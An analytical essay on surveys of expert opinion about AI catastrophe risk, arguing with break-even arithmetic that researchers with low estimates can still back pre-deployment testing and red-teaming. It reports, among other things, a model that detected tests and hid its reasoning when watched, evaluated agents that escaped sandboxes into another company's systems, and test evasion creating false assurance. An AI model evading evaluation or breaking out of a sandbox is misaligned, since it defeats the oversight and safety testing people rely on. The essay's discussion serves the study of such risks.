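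AI Impacts' data give only modest support to the link between exposure and concern. On the direct extinction questions in 2023, people who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little or very little. Grace and colleagues report a much larger gap on the question about long-run impact, where 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. The 71% figure is hard to reconcile with the same appendix's median of 5% for people who had thought more, since a group's median cannot be 5% if 71% of its members answered above 10%. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the medians are safer to rely on.

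People did not need to know the technical arguments to think catastrophe worth worrying about. Among Field's respondents, 77% wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence. At least 63% of those who did not know the concept must therefore have wanted researchers to be concerned.

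## Support for testing, red-teaming and other specific practices

Support for giving safety research more priority is separate from support for specific steps that AI companies should take before releasing a model. The usual proposals are pre-deployment testing (checking a system for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release), red-teaming (having people or programs attack a system to find its failures) and audits by outsiders. Specialists in AI safety and governance almost unanimously support all three, but the surveys that show this do not report how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. Views are more mixed among researchers outside these specialties. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing about catastrophe, misuse and regulation.

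### Fifty proposals and very few objections

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 specialists what companies trying to build AGI should do. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the companies trying to build it. They invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, think tanks and non-profits, and 55% replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies.

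Respondents rated up to 50 statements on a five-point scale, with a separate "I don't know". The one on red-teaming read "AGI labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models". On the average statement, 85% agreed somewhat or strongly and fewer than 5% disagreed. Seven practices won agreement from 50 of the 51 respondents:

- risk assessment before deployment
- evaluations for dangerous capabilities
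- third-party audits of models
- external red-teaming
- restrictions on how people can use a model
- monitoring of deployed systems
- internal review of research before publication, which a strong majority of machine-learning researchers had also supported in the 2019 survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021)

One person opposed audits and one opposed red-teaming. Nobody opposed risk assessment or dangerous-capability evaluations.

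At most one of the 51 respondents did not support red-teaming, so if ten of them put the chance of catastrophe below 5%, at least nine of those ten supported it. But Schuett and colleagues do not report asking about the probability of catastrophe, so we don't know how many respondents, if any, thought it unlikely.

Respondents could agree with the statements without fearing extinction. The one on dangerous capabilities, for example, listed misuse and manipulation alongside power-seeking, so it would have appealed to someone who worries mainly about fraud. Schuett and colleagues also suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement, because the statements left open how and when a company should act. Support was lower for more specific statements. 98% wanted "appropriate safety restrictions" on powerful models, 92% wanted companies to release them in stages, and 76% agreed that companies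 should strongly consider releasing them only through an interface that lets customers use them without obtaining a copy.

### Which measures experts expect to work

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed a wider group of experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They approached 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and 76 (25%) completed the survey. Respondents judged whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks drawn from the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and CBRN and other serious threats to public health. They were asked to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised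 them.

The table compares five practices that appear in some form in both surveys. The last column gives the range, across risks, of the share of experts who thought each measure would work.

| Practice | Companies should do it (Schuett and colleagues) | Of whom strongly agree, as a share of all | Would reduce the risk (Uuk and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 98% | 92% | 70–86% |
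| Third-party audit before release | 98% | 84% | 62–87% |
| External red-teaming; outside review of a company's testing | 98% | 82% | 63–83% |
| Reporting safety incidents | 96% | 76% | 70–91% |
| Pausing over dangerous capabilities; halting at a limit set by a third party | 92% | 75% | 51–78% |

The figures in the last column are lower, but they come from different respondents, who were asked what would work rather than what companies should do. They do not show that experts like these practices less once the law requires them. Uuk and colleagues did not ask respondents to weigh the costs of a measure, and they warn that an expert may think it effective and still not want it adopted. Their percentages are therefore not endorsements in the sense used for the AI Impacts surveys.

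When respondents chose the ten measures they thought would work best together, almost two thirds included third-party audits. But some commented that auditors have no standard methods and need real independence, and several thought that companies assessing their own models would be biased towards releasing them. Few respondents doubted that the measures were technically feasible. Identity checks on customers drew the most doubt, with only 9% considering them infeasible.

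Like the earlier survey, the paper does not report an estimate of how likely catastrophe is. Extinction is not among the four risks, so an expert who thinks it impossible could still rate audits highly because they might catch a biased model or one that helps someone attack a power grid.

### Why specialists' agreement says little about sceptics

Both teams looked for people who knew the subject, so their samples are well suited to finding out what specialists recommend but poorly suited to finding out what sceptics think. Schuett and colleagues chose people with track records in AGI safety and governance, and they concede that their list probably favoured experts they already knew. The 33 respondents who agreed to be named include Stuart Russell and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written at length about existential risk.

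Non-response is a smaller problem in that survey. Even if all 41 people who did not reply had opposed red-teaming, 50 of the 92 invited (54%) would still have supported it. But the 92 were not meant to represent AI researchers in general.

People who think catastrophe is likely have more reason to make a career of preventing it, and the safety researchers in Field's survey were much more worried than the other respondents. A sample of safety specialists will therefore probably include few people who think catastrophe is unlikely.

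The few sceptics in a survey of AI governance specialists will be unusual. Suppose a profession has 1,000 sceptics, half of whom support outside audits, and the supporters are nine times as likely as the others to work on AI governance. The survey would then find that 90% of sceptics support audits, although the true figure is 50%. Asking respondents how likely they think catastrophe is would identify the sceptics, but it wouldn't correct the overestimate.

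This is less of a problem in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, because 47 of its 76 respondents specialised in something other than AI safety. Many of those 47 also thought audits effective. Even if all 29 AI safety experts did, at least 38% of the others must have agreed for the risk where audits scored lowest, and at least 79% for the risk where they scored highest.

Even so, the other specialists were experts on harms from AI. The team found some of them through colleagues' recommendations and its own professional networks. People from industry made up 17% of those the team approached but 8% of those who finished the questionnaire. Another 29 people started it but did not finish. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the people most worried about AI may be overrepresented.

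### What doubters among language researchers thought in 2022

Michael and colleagues ran their survey in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Despite its age, it is more useful here because they analysed answers only from people who had written at least two papers for the main computational-linguistics venues in the previous three years. The sample leaned towards the United States and towards users of Twitter, where 37% of respondents had heard about the survey. However, only four of the survey's 32 statements concerned AGI and major risks, so probably few people took part because they feared catastrophe.

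Respondents had to lean toward agreeing or disagreeing with each statement unless they opted out. The 64% who rejected the claim that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war are the closest group in the survey to researchers who think AI catastrophe unlikely. Some respondents objected that nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed to a milder statement, so some of the 64% did expect serious harm of a lesser kind.

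Among respondents, 59% agreed that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that "can easily be used in harmful ways", and 58% wanted researchers in the field to make understanding AGI and its benefits and risks a significant priority. Only 41% thought governments should regulate the development and deployment of language-processing systems.

The calculation used earlier for safety research implies that at least 36% of the doubters agreed with the statement on misuse, at least 34% with the one on AGI, and at least 8% with the one on regulation. These minimums are rough because the published percentages leave out people who did not take a side, who may differ from one statement to the next. If a tenth of respondents opted out of each statement, the minimum for misuse could be as low as 19%, and the minimum for regulation would be zero.

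Michael and colleagues also list the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the questionnaire, which narrows the range a good deal. The weakest correlation on the list is 0.28. The correlations of catastrophe with misuse and with regulation aren't on the list, so neither can be much stronger than 0.28 in either direction. The table shows what that implies if each answer is reduced to agreement or disagreement.

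| Statement | All respondents | Doubters, if they are less supportive (correlation 0.28) | Doubters, if they are more supportive (correlation −0.28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 59% | 49% | 69% |
| Governments should regulate language systems | 41% | 31% | 51% |

About half or more of the researchers who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe thought it wrong to release easily misused systems, and roughly 30 to 50 percent wanted regulation. These are rough estimates because the published correlations use the full range of answers, from "disagree" to "agree". But they come from ordinary researchers and don't require guessing how many sceptics there are in a group of safety specialists.

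Even at a correlation of 0.28, only about 59% of the researchers who found a catastrophe plausible would have wanted governments to regulate AI. Doubt about catastrophe therefore can't be the only reason overall support for regulation was low.

None of the statements mentioned testing or red-teaming. Someone who thinks it is wrong to release an easily misused system has a reason to want systems checked for misuse before release, but may still object to a particular test or to letting outsiders run it.

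### Voluntary practices and legal duties

Some researchers seem to accept a moral rule without wanting a law, since 59% called it unethical to release an easily misused system but only 41% wanted government regulation. If everyone took a side on both statements, at least 18% of respondents agreed with the first and rejected the second. But the statements also differ in scope. The one on regulation covered every language-processing system, including harmless ones, and respondents remarked that their answer depended on the use and on whether the law would apply to development or deployment. Michael and colleagues had meant the regulation statement to be a weak one, in favour of any regulation at all.

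Schuett and colleagues asked what companies "should" do, so respondents could have either company policy or legislation in mind when they agreed. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required. To isolate how a legal requirement affects responses, a survey would have to describe the same practice to two comparable groups, as voluntary to one and as legally required to the other.

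Some statements in the 2023 survey involve governments, which gives a partial answer. The table lists them alongside the proposals with the least support. The number of answers varies because some statements were optional.

| Companies should ... | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or don't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| report accidents and near misses to state bodies and other companies | 96% | 2% | 2% | 51 |
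| register large training runs with a state body | 78% | 10% | 12% | 51 |
| notify a state body before deploying a powerful model | 73% | 10% | 18% | 51 |
| let researchers from other companies examine models before deployment | 59% | 15% | 26% | 39 |
| not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 57% | 16% | 27% | 37 |
| notify other companies before deploying a powerful model | 42% | 13% | 45% | 38 |

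Nearly all of these specialists wanted companies to report accidents to the state, so they did not object to government involvement in itself. Support was weaker for giving notice before anything had gone wrong, and weakest for giving it to competitors. Even on that, more were uncertain than opposed. For each of the 50 practices, no more than 16% of those who rated it disagreed.

Company staff may be warier of constraints on their own work. On a scale from −2 to 2, their mean score for notifying a state body was 0.55, compared with 1.45 among academics. For pausing when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, the means were 1.36 and 1.91. Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any single practice, as one would expect from samples this small (25 company staff and about half as many academics).

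The survey reported that company staff were more supportive than academics overall (means of 1.54 and 1.16), but this result is doubtful because averaging the 50 separate scores in the appendix gives about 1.4 for both groups. The survey is therefore weak evidence that people who build the most advanced systems are the keenest on safeguards.

### Newer surveys of experts

More recent evidence shows that people can be optimistic about AI and still want more oversight. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 (*How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*) and more than 1,000 AI experts (Werner, 2025, *Americans and AI Experts Split on Artificial Intelligence’s Future, Pew Study Finds*). Of the experts, 56% expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public (*AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are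 wary, Pew survey shows*, 2025). While 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, 15% of experts were.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that both the U.S. public and AI experts worried more about too little government regulation than about too much. General pessimism about AI does not easily explain the experts' concern.

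However, nearly half of the optimists in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave catastrophe a probability of 5% or more, so optimists don't necessarily think it unlikely. Pew's result also doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become more supportive of regulation since 2022. Someone who wants only a few light rules can still fear that the government will make none, so worry about weak regulation can be widespread even where few people want strict regulation. Nor does the result show which practices experts think the rules should require.

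*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, did ask experts for probabilities, though for much milder disasters than extinction. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks using the Delphi method, which gathers judgements over several rounds to show where experts agree and disagree. According to MIT Sloan, they considered the years 2025 to 2030 under two scenarios, one in which governments and organisations continue as they are and another in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

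According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if there is no change of course. The number fell to five with cost-effective efforts, although *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that all 24 stayed above 5%. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

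These estimates cannot show which respondents think catastrophe unlikely. According to IDM, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single severe hurricane can cost more than $100 billion, so an expert could give such an event a 10% chance and still think human extinction almost impossible. The published probabilities under cost-effective mitigation are also averages, which a few very worried experts can raise.

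The panel also has the same weakness as the earlier specialist surveys. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk and governance practitioners and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes among the panel's members. The experts rated risks and responsibilities, not audits or red-teaming, so the study doesn't show which efforts they had in mind. But the drop from 18 risks to five shows that they expected affordable precautions to prevent much harm well short of extinction. Anyone who expects the same has a reason to want powerful models tested before release, even if they put the chance of human extinction close to zero.

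## Why a low estimate can still justify safety work

A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% can want powerful models tested without contradicting herself. Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on its cost and effectiveness as well as the likelihood of the danger, which is why people fit smoke alarms in houses they do not expect to burn down. She can also reject a more expensive precaution against the same danger, and simple arithmetic shows which precautions are worth the cost.

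### The break-even probability

Suppose a safety measure costs c and brings a benefit b by reducing ordinary harms such as fraud or faulty software. Let p be the catastrophe estimate without the measure, r the fraction of that probability the measure removes, and L the loss a catastrophe would cause. On average the measure prevents a loss of p × r × L, so it is worth its cost if b + p × r × L is more than c. Solving for p gives the break-even probability, the catastrophe estimate above which the measure is worth its cost:

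p* = (c − b) / (r × L)

The table uses invented figures to compare a testing programme with a delay in releasing new models. L is set at $1,000 trillion, about eight years of the world's economic output.

| Measure | Cost (c) | Ordinary benefit (b) | Cut in risk (r) | Break-even probability (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | $1 billion | none | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Testing | $1 billion | $0.9 billion | 0.1% | 0.01% |
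| Testing | $1 billion | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0% |
| Delay | $1 trillion | none | 1% | 10% |

For a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, testing prevents an expected loss of $10 billion at a cost of $1 billion, even with no ordinary benefits. The delay prevents an expected loss of $100 billion at a cost of $1 trillion. She should back the testing and oppose the delay, while a colleague at 20% should back both. They would give the same answer to a survey question about testing, although their estimates differ by a factor of twenty. In the third row, ordinary benefits cover the whole cost, so the practice is justified whatever the catastrophe estimate.

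These sums count everyone's costs and benefits, but a company weighing only its own would get a different result. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most about $1 trillion in a catastrophe, however much everyone else loses. If L is $1 trillion, the break-even probability in the first row rises from 0.1% to 100%. Kolt (2024, *Washington University Law Review*) argues that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm it causes, and that competition pushes leading laboratories to put performance first. Someone with a low estimate can therefore expect companies to test too little if left alone, and want society to give safety higher priority.

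### Estimates that assume the work will be done

A researcher's estimate of catastrophe can be low because she expects safety work to reduce the risk. Similarly, air passengers think a crash very unlikely largely because mechanics inspect the planes, and few of them conclude that the inspections are unnecessary. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk would be 10% if nobody worked on safety, expects that work to remove four fifths of it, and so writes 2% on the questionnaire. The p in the formula is her 10%. Using 2% instead would undervalue the work by a factor of five.

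Some of the people most worried about AI say openly that the risk depends on how carefully people develop it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026), who was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that this would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Two people who agree about how dangerous careless development would be can still give very different estimates of the risk, because they expect different amounts of care.

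Sceptics' low estimates can also depend on safety work they expect to be done. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a well-known sceptical position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They discuss the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it seizes the world's resources to do it. They argue that no organisation would give a system that much power before it had proved reliable in less critical work, and that a system without common sense would fail those earlier trials. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem and note that developers already look for it in safety evaluations. Their case would be much weaker without these trials and evaluations. In slides based on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan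 answers the question of how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

The AI Impacts questions do not specify how much safety work to assume, so it is unknown how many respondents who gave low estimates reason this way. Few people could give a reliable second estimate for a world without that work. A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum post *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* remarks on how hard it is to bet on what would happen "without intervention from a community that is intervening a lot".

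This argument justifies only the safety work that the low estimate assumes. A person who expects present efforts to be enough should therefore answer that safety research needs about the same priority as now. The argument supports a higher priority only if her estimate assumes an increase in safety work that has not happened yet.

### What a test can reveal

Testing can be valuable even if it prevents nothing directly, because the result may change what people do next. The researcher whose estimate is 1% opposes the $1 trillion delay because its break-even probability is 10%. Suppose a test has a 4% chance of an alarming result that would raise her estimate to 20%, and that a reassuring result would lower it to about 0.2% (these figures are also invented). Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates average 1%, as they must if her present estimate is consistent.

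After an alarming result, the delay would prevent an expected loss of $2 trillion at a cost of $1 trillion, a net gain of $1 trillion. A 4% chance of that gain is worth $40 billion, forty times the cost of the testing programme. Economists call this the value of information. It is zero if no result could change the person's mind or if nobody will act on the results.

The second condition may not hold in practice. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes how OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026 even though testers had told the company they could not tell whether the model was safe. A sceptic who expected every company to respond like that would have much less reason to pay for tests.

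Narayanan and Kapoor think research is particularly likely to reduce uncertainty about the risk of catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster from an advanced AI that acts against its developer's or user's intentions. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the estimate reflected only gaps in their measurements, and further observation settled the matter. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would reveal little about whether a war will come in the next decade. They call a risk "speculative" if research might show that it is really zero. They consider this a reason to fund research, although in ordinary speech the word is an excuse to ignore something. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right.

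Waiting for better evidence before preparing can also be a mistake. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should prepare early because they will need years to build institutions that could oversee very powerful AI, and starting once the systems exist would be too late. This argument assumes a real possibility of such systems within ten years, but it does not require believing that they would be catastrophic.

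### Harms short of catastrophe

Researchers' concerns suggest that the ordinary benefit b could be large. Of the eleven scenarios in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the table lists the five that the most respondents said deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years, with figures from Grace and colleagues. The last two columns use the earlier formula to give the smallest possible share of respondents who both held that level of concern and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5% or below 10%.

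| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern | Minimum among those below 5% | Minimum among those below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 67% | 77% |
| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 50% | 66% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 36% | 56% |
| Authoritarian rulers controlling their populations | 73% | 36% | 56% |
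| Worse economic inequality | 71% | 31% | 53% |

At least two thirds of the low-probability respondents must have thought false information deserved serious concern, and more than a third must have thought the same of dangerous groups and their tools. Katja Grace told Scientific American in early 2024 that the different concerns together are a reason to be careful.

Grace and colleagues warn that a respondent may call a scenario concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and that they cannot tell from their data which reason applies. This matters little for the break-even calculation, since greater likelihood and greater severity both raise the expected harm. Whether safety work would reduce the harm at all matters more. Red-teamers can discover that a model gives useful advice on making a virus, and developers can then fix the model or restrict access to it, but testing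 before release will do little about inequality.

Even for misuse, the benefit may be smaller than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who uses AI to research a company's employees and write emails that trick them into giving away passwords. Each request is innocent by itself, and the model has no information about whether the emails are for marketing or fraud. They conclude that email filters, secure browsers and staff training protect people better than attempts to make a model that nobody can misuse. If they are right, b is large for some practices and small for others. A respondent who thinks catastrophe unlikely could then favour research on reliability but have little interest in research on long-term existential risks, although AI Impacts' definition of AI safety research includes both.

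### Guesses multiplied by guesses

Nobody knows r or L, and reasonable values of either can change the conclusion that a researcher at 1% can back testing and reject delay. If testing removes 0.001% of the risk instead of 0.1%, its break-even probability in the first row rises from 0.1% to 10%, and she should oppose it. Valuing each of eight billion lives at $10 million, roughly what American agencies use when they weigh safety rules, gives a loss of $80,000 trillion. The break-even probability of the delay then falls from 10% to about 0.13%, and she should support it.

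Narayanan and Kapoor reject basing policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game. There is no record of similar events or precise model for AI catastrophe, so the probabilities are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of a policy are just as uncertain, and a restriction meant to reduce the risk might increase it. The argument goes back to their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they list among their most important in *At a glance*.

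Their criticism weakens the case for an expensive delay much more than the case for cheap testing. The break-even method only requires an estimate accurate enough to tell whether the risk of catastrophe is above a threshold, and for a cheap measure that threshold may be so low that most estimates exceed it. If a measure's ordinary benefits cover its cost and it does not make a catastrophe more likely, the measure is justified whatever p and L are. Narayanan and Kapoor's own rule supports the same conclusion, since they prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the RAND Corporation, takes a similar approach, proposing policies intended to work across a range of possible rates of AI progress.

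Uncertainty about p can also raise the figure that a sceptic ought to use. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning gives 0.1%, but she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that colleagues who say 10% understand the matter better. Her combined estimate should be about 1.1%, most of which comes from the colleagues' figure. Williams (2026) offers some grounds for taking such colleagues seriously in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The people who expect AI to surpass humans soon and transform the world include pioneers of the field and forecasters with impressive records, so it would be wrong to dismiss them as charlatans. Respondents who report only the estimate from their own reasoning will look more dismissive of the risk than their views on policy would suggest.

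### Small probabilities of enormous losses

A more serious objection is that the formula can justify almost anything. If L includes all the people who might ever live, it could be a million times larger than in the example, and the break-even probability for the $1 trillion delay would drop to one in ten million. Anyone who isn't almost certain that AI is harmless would then have to support the delay and, by the same reasoning, a permanent ban. The argument would no longer explain how anyone could support testing but oppose delay.

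One reply is that 1% and 4% are not tiny probabilities. Engineers and regulators routinely guard against far less likely accidents, and this is generally considered reasonable. The reply applies to much of the low-probability group, but not to respondents who answered 0% or 1% and meant something like one in a million. Their support for safety work has to rest mainly on its ordinary benefits.

Another reply is that expensive measures can themselves do enormous harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models, but also warns that not building AI would deprive people of cures for disease or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. Since r has to be the net effect on the chance of disaster, a measure that drastic might have a negative r. If r is negative, a larger L makes the measure look worse, so imagining a bigger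 catastrophe cannot settle whether the measure is justified. A test of a single model is less likely to have such far-reaching side effects, so an estimate of its r is easier to believe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply on political grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They doubt that anyone can quantify the harm of breaking this principle. Requiring licences to build AI models limits freedom in this way, but funding research into defences does not. Someone who accepts the principle can therefore support the research even if their estimate of catastrophe is very low, and oppose licences even if it is fairly high.

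### When safety work does harm

Safety work can also concentrate power. If only a few companies can afford to meet a requirement, or only a few are allowed to hold the most capable models, those companies gain control over a technology that everyone else depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this from "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They fear that when many products run on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, as happened when computer worms attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They add that outside researchers would lose the access they need to study the models' safety.

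Broad policies can also cause other losses. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, supports laws to keep humans in control of AI development. It also warns that fear of self-improving AI could lead to bans on progress in fields such as biomedicine, and to policies that ignore the harm to economic growth and national security. Those losses belong in c, because leaving them out would make c look small for almost any measure.

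The more direct danger of testing is false assurance. According to Rodriguez, Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. Good behaviour in such a test may show only that the model detected the test.

In the earlier example, the test raised the alarm in 80% of the cases that would have ended in catastrophe. Suppose dangerous models now escape notice in half of those cases, so the figure falls to 40%, while false alarms stay as common. The value of the test falls from $40 billion to $4 billion. A reassuring result should now lower the estimated probability of catastrophe from 1% to about 0.6%, but managers who still assumed the 80% detection rate would lower it to 0.2%. They would then drop precautions that are worthwhile at 0.6% but not at 0.2%, leaving people less safe than if nobody had run the test.

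The weakened test in this example is still worth four times what it costs, as long as people read the results with suitable doubt. The objection is a good reason to use several kinds of test and to keep other safeguards after a good result. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful than Rodriguez about detecting deception, because developers can examine the inside of a model and use AI to help. They concede that the value of examining a model this way depends on the system's design and on how much developers spend on making models interpretable.

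### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to estimate the probability of catastrophe, so nobody can place them above or below 5%. They belong with the sceptics because they regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They expect AI to develop over decades and under human control, much as electricity and the internet did. If it does, they think discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press will matter far more than misalignment.

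Some researchers who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely still support many safety measures. *AI as Normal Technology* proposes a general strategy of resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. It recommends more funding for research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reports of harmful incidents, early warning systems, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. The paper describes these as "no regret" policies, meaning they would help however AI turns out, and presents them as measures that experts with very different beliefs about the risks could agree on.

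Their position on particular practices is clearest in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They say they already agree with people more worried about AI on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research. They want AI-assisted red-teaming for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses as well as technology companies. Against biological attacks, they suggest screening orders for synthetic biology products and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find the gaps before an attacker does.

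They support pre-deployment testing more mildly. They describe a rumoured executive order, under which companies would volunteer to have models evaluated before release, as "relatively low on the scale of extraordinary interventions". Their reason for supporting such evaluations is unrelated to extinction: if done well, the evaluations could give defenders more time to prepare for a new capability.

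Narayanan and Kapoor oppose compulsory licences for AI models and restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They judge a policy more harshly the more it restricts people because of harms that have not yet occurred, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They also doubt the restrictions would work. Governments can track the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, but the methods for building AI are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, governments would have to impose ever stricter controls, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could make them all ineffective.

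In terms of the formula, Narayanan and Kapoor object to licensing because they think c is high and r is small or even negative. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% could agree with them, and someone who put it at 1% could disagree if they thought c was low and r was high. *AI is not normal technology* rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons.

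They admit that their approach has its own risk. They would promote competition and open models to give defenders everywhere good tools, but this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if one ever appeared. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course. A reader who sees a 10% chance of such an AI may find this too relaxed.

Narayanan has since allowed more room for a break with the past. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture at the machine-learning conference ICML in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the "normal technology" view as holding unless and until some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He said people should take this possibility seriously. In a September post, he argued that control depends on people remaining involved at enough points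 in the process, and that full recursive self-improvement could upset this. He called such a closed loop a more important and more tractable target for regulation than the amount of computing power used to train a model. He did not say that catastrophe had become likely, but he now names a specific development that he would regulate in advance, which is closer to the precautionary approach than his objections to licensing might suggest.

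### LeCun's case for better engineering

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and later founded AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (*Fortune*, 1 October 2026). If the estimated probability of catastrophe is zero, the p × r × L term is also zero, and only ordinary benefits can justify a safety measure.

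LeCun nevertheless thinks that some AI companies have been careless. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blames leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers run untrusted software. El Destape's *Está delirando*, an Argentine account of the same interview, adds that he thinks the agents did what their makers had designed them to do and that better security would have prevented the break-in. The break-in was bad enough by itself for LeCun to want secure sandboxes, which people who fear an AI takeover also want because they see a break-in as a warning of worse to come.

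Yann LeCun opposes slowing AI development. At a press event in Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current systems are not clever enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, iNews24). He expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, without a sudden leap to a system that could dominate people. He also said that developers can adjust language models to avoid giving dangerous answers, and that building AI is safer than building jets if people set appropriate safety standards. Manufacturers test jets exhaustively, and regulators must certify them before they carry passengers, so the comparison, taken literally, would justify more pre-deployment testing than most AI companies do.

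According to El Destape, LeCun's main worry about regulation is that large technology companies will shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors. He has a stake in this because he runs one of those newer companies, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't, have a similar fear of concentration. The objection is strongest for rules with high fixed costs, which only large companies can absorb. A requirement to isolate agents properly during tests would be harder to use against new competitors.

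### Dietterich's call for risk analysis

Thomas Dietterich objected to the AI Impacts survey without giving an estimate of his own, so he should not be counted as a low-probability respondent. He wanted more work on risk, and told Scientific American in early 2024 that useful answers would require funding for research "to carefully assess each risk and benefit". He also complained that the survey focused on how much people should worry instead of asking about analysing the relevant risks and setting policy to reduce them.

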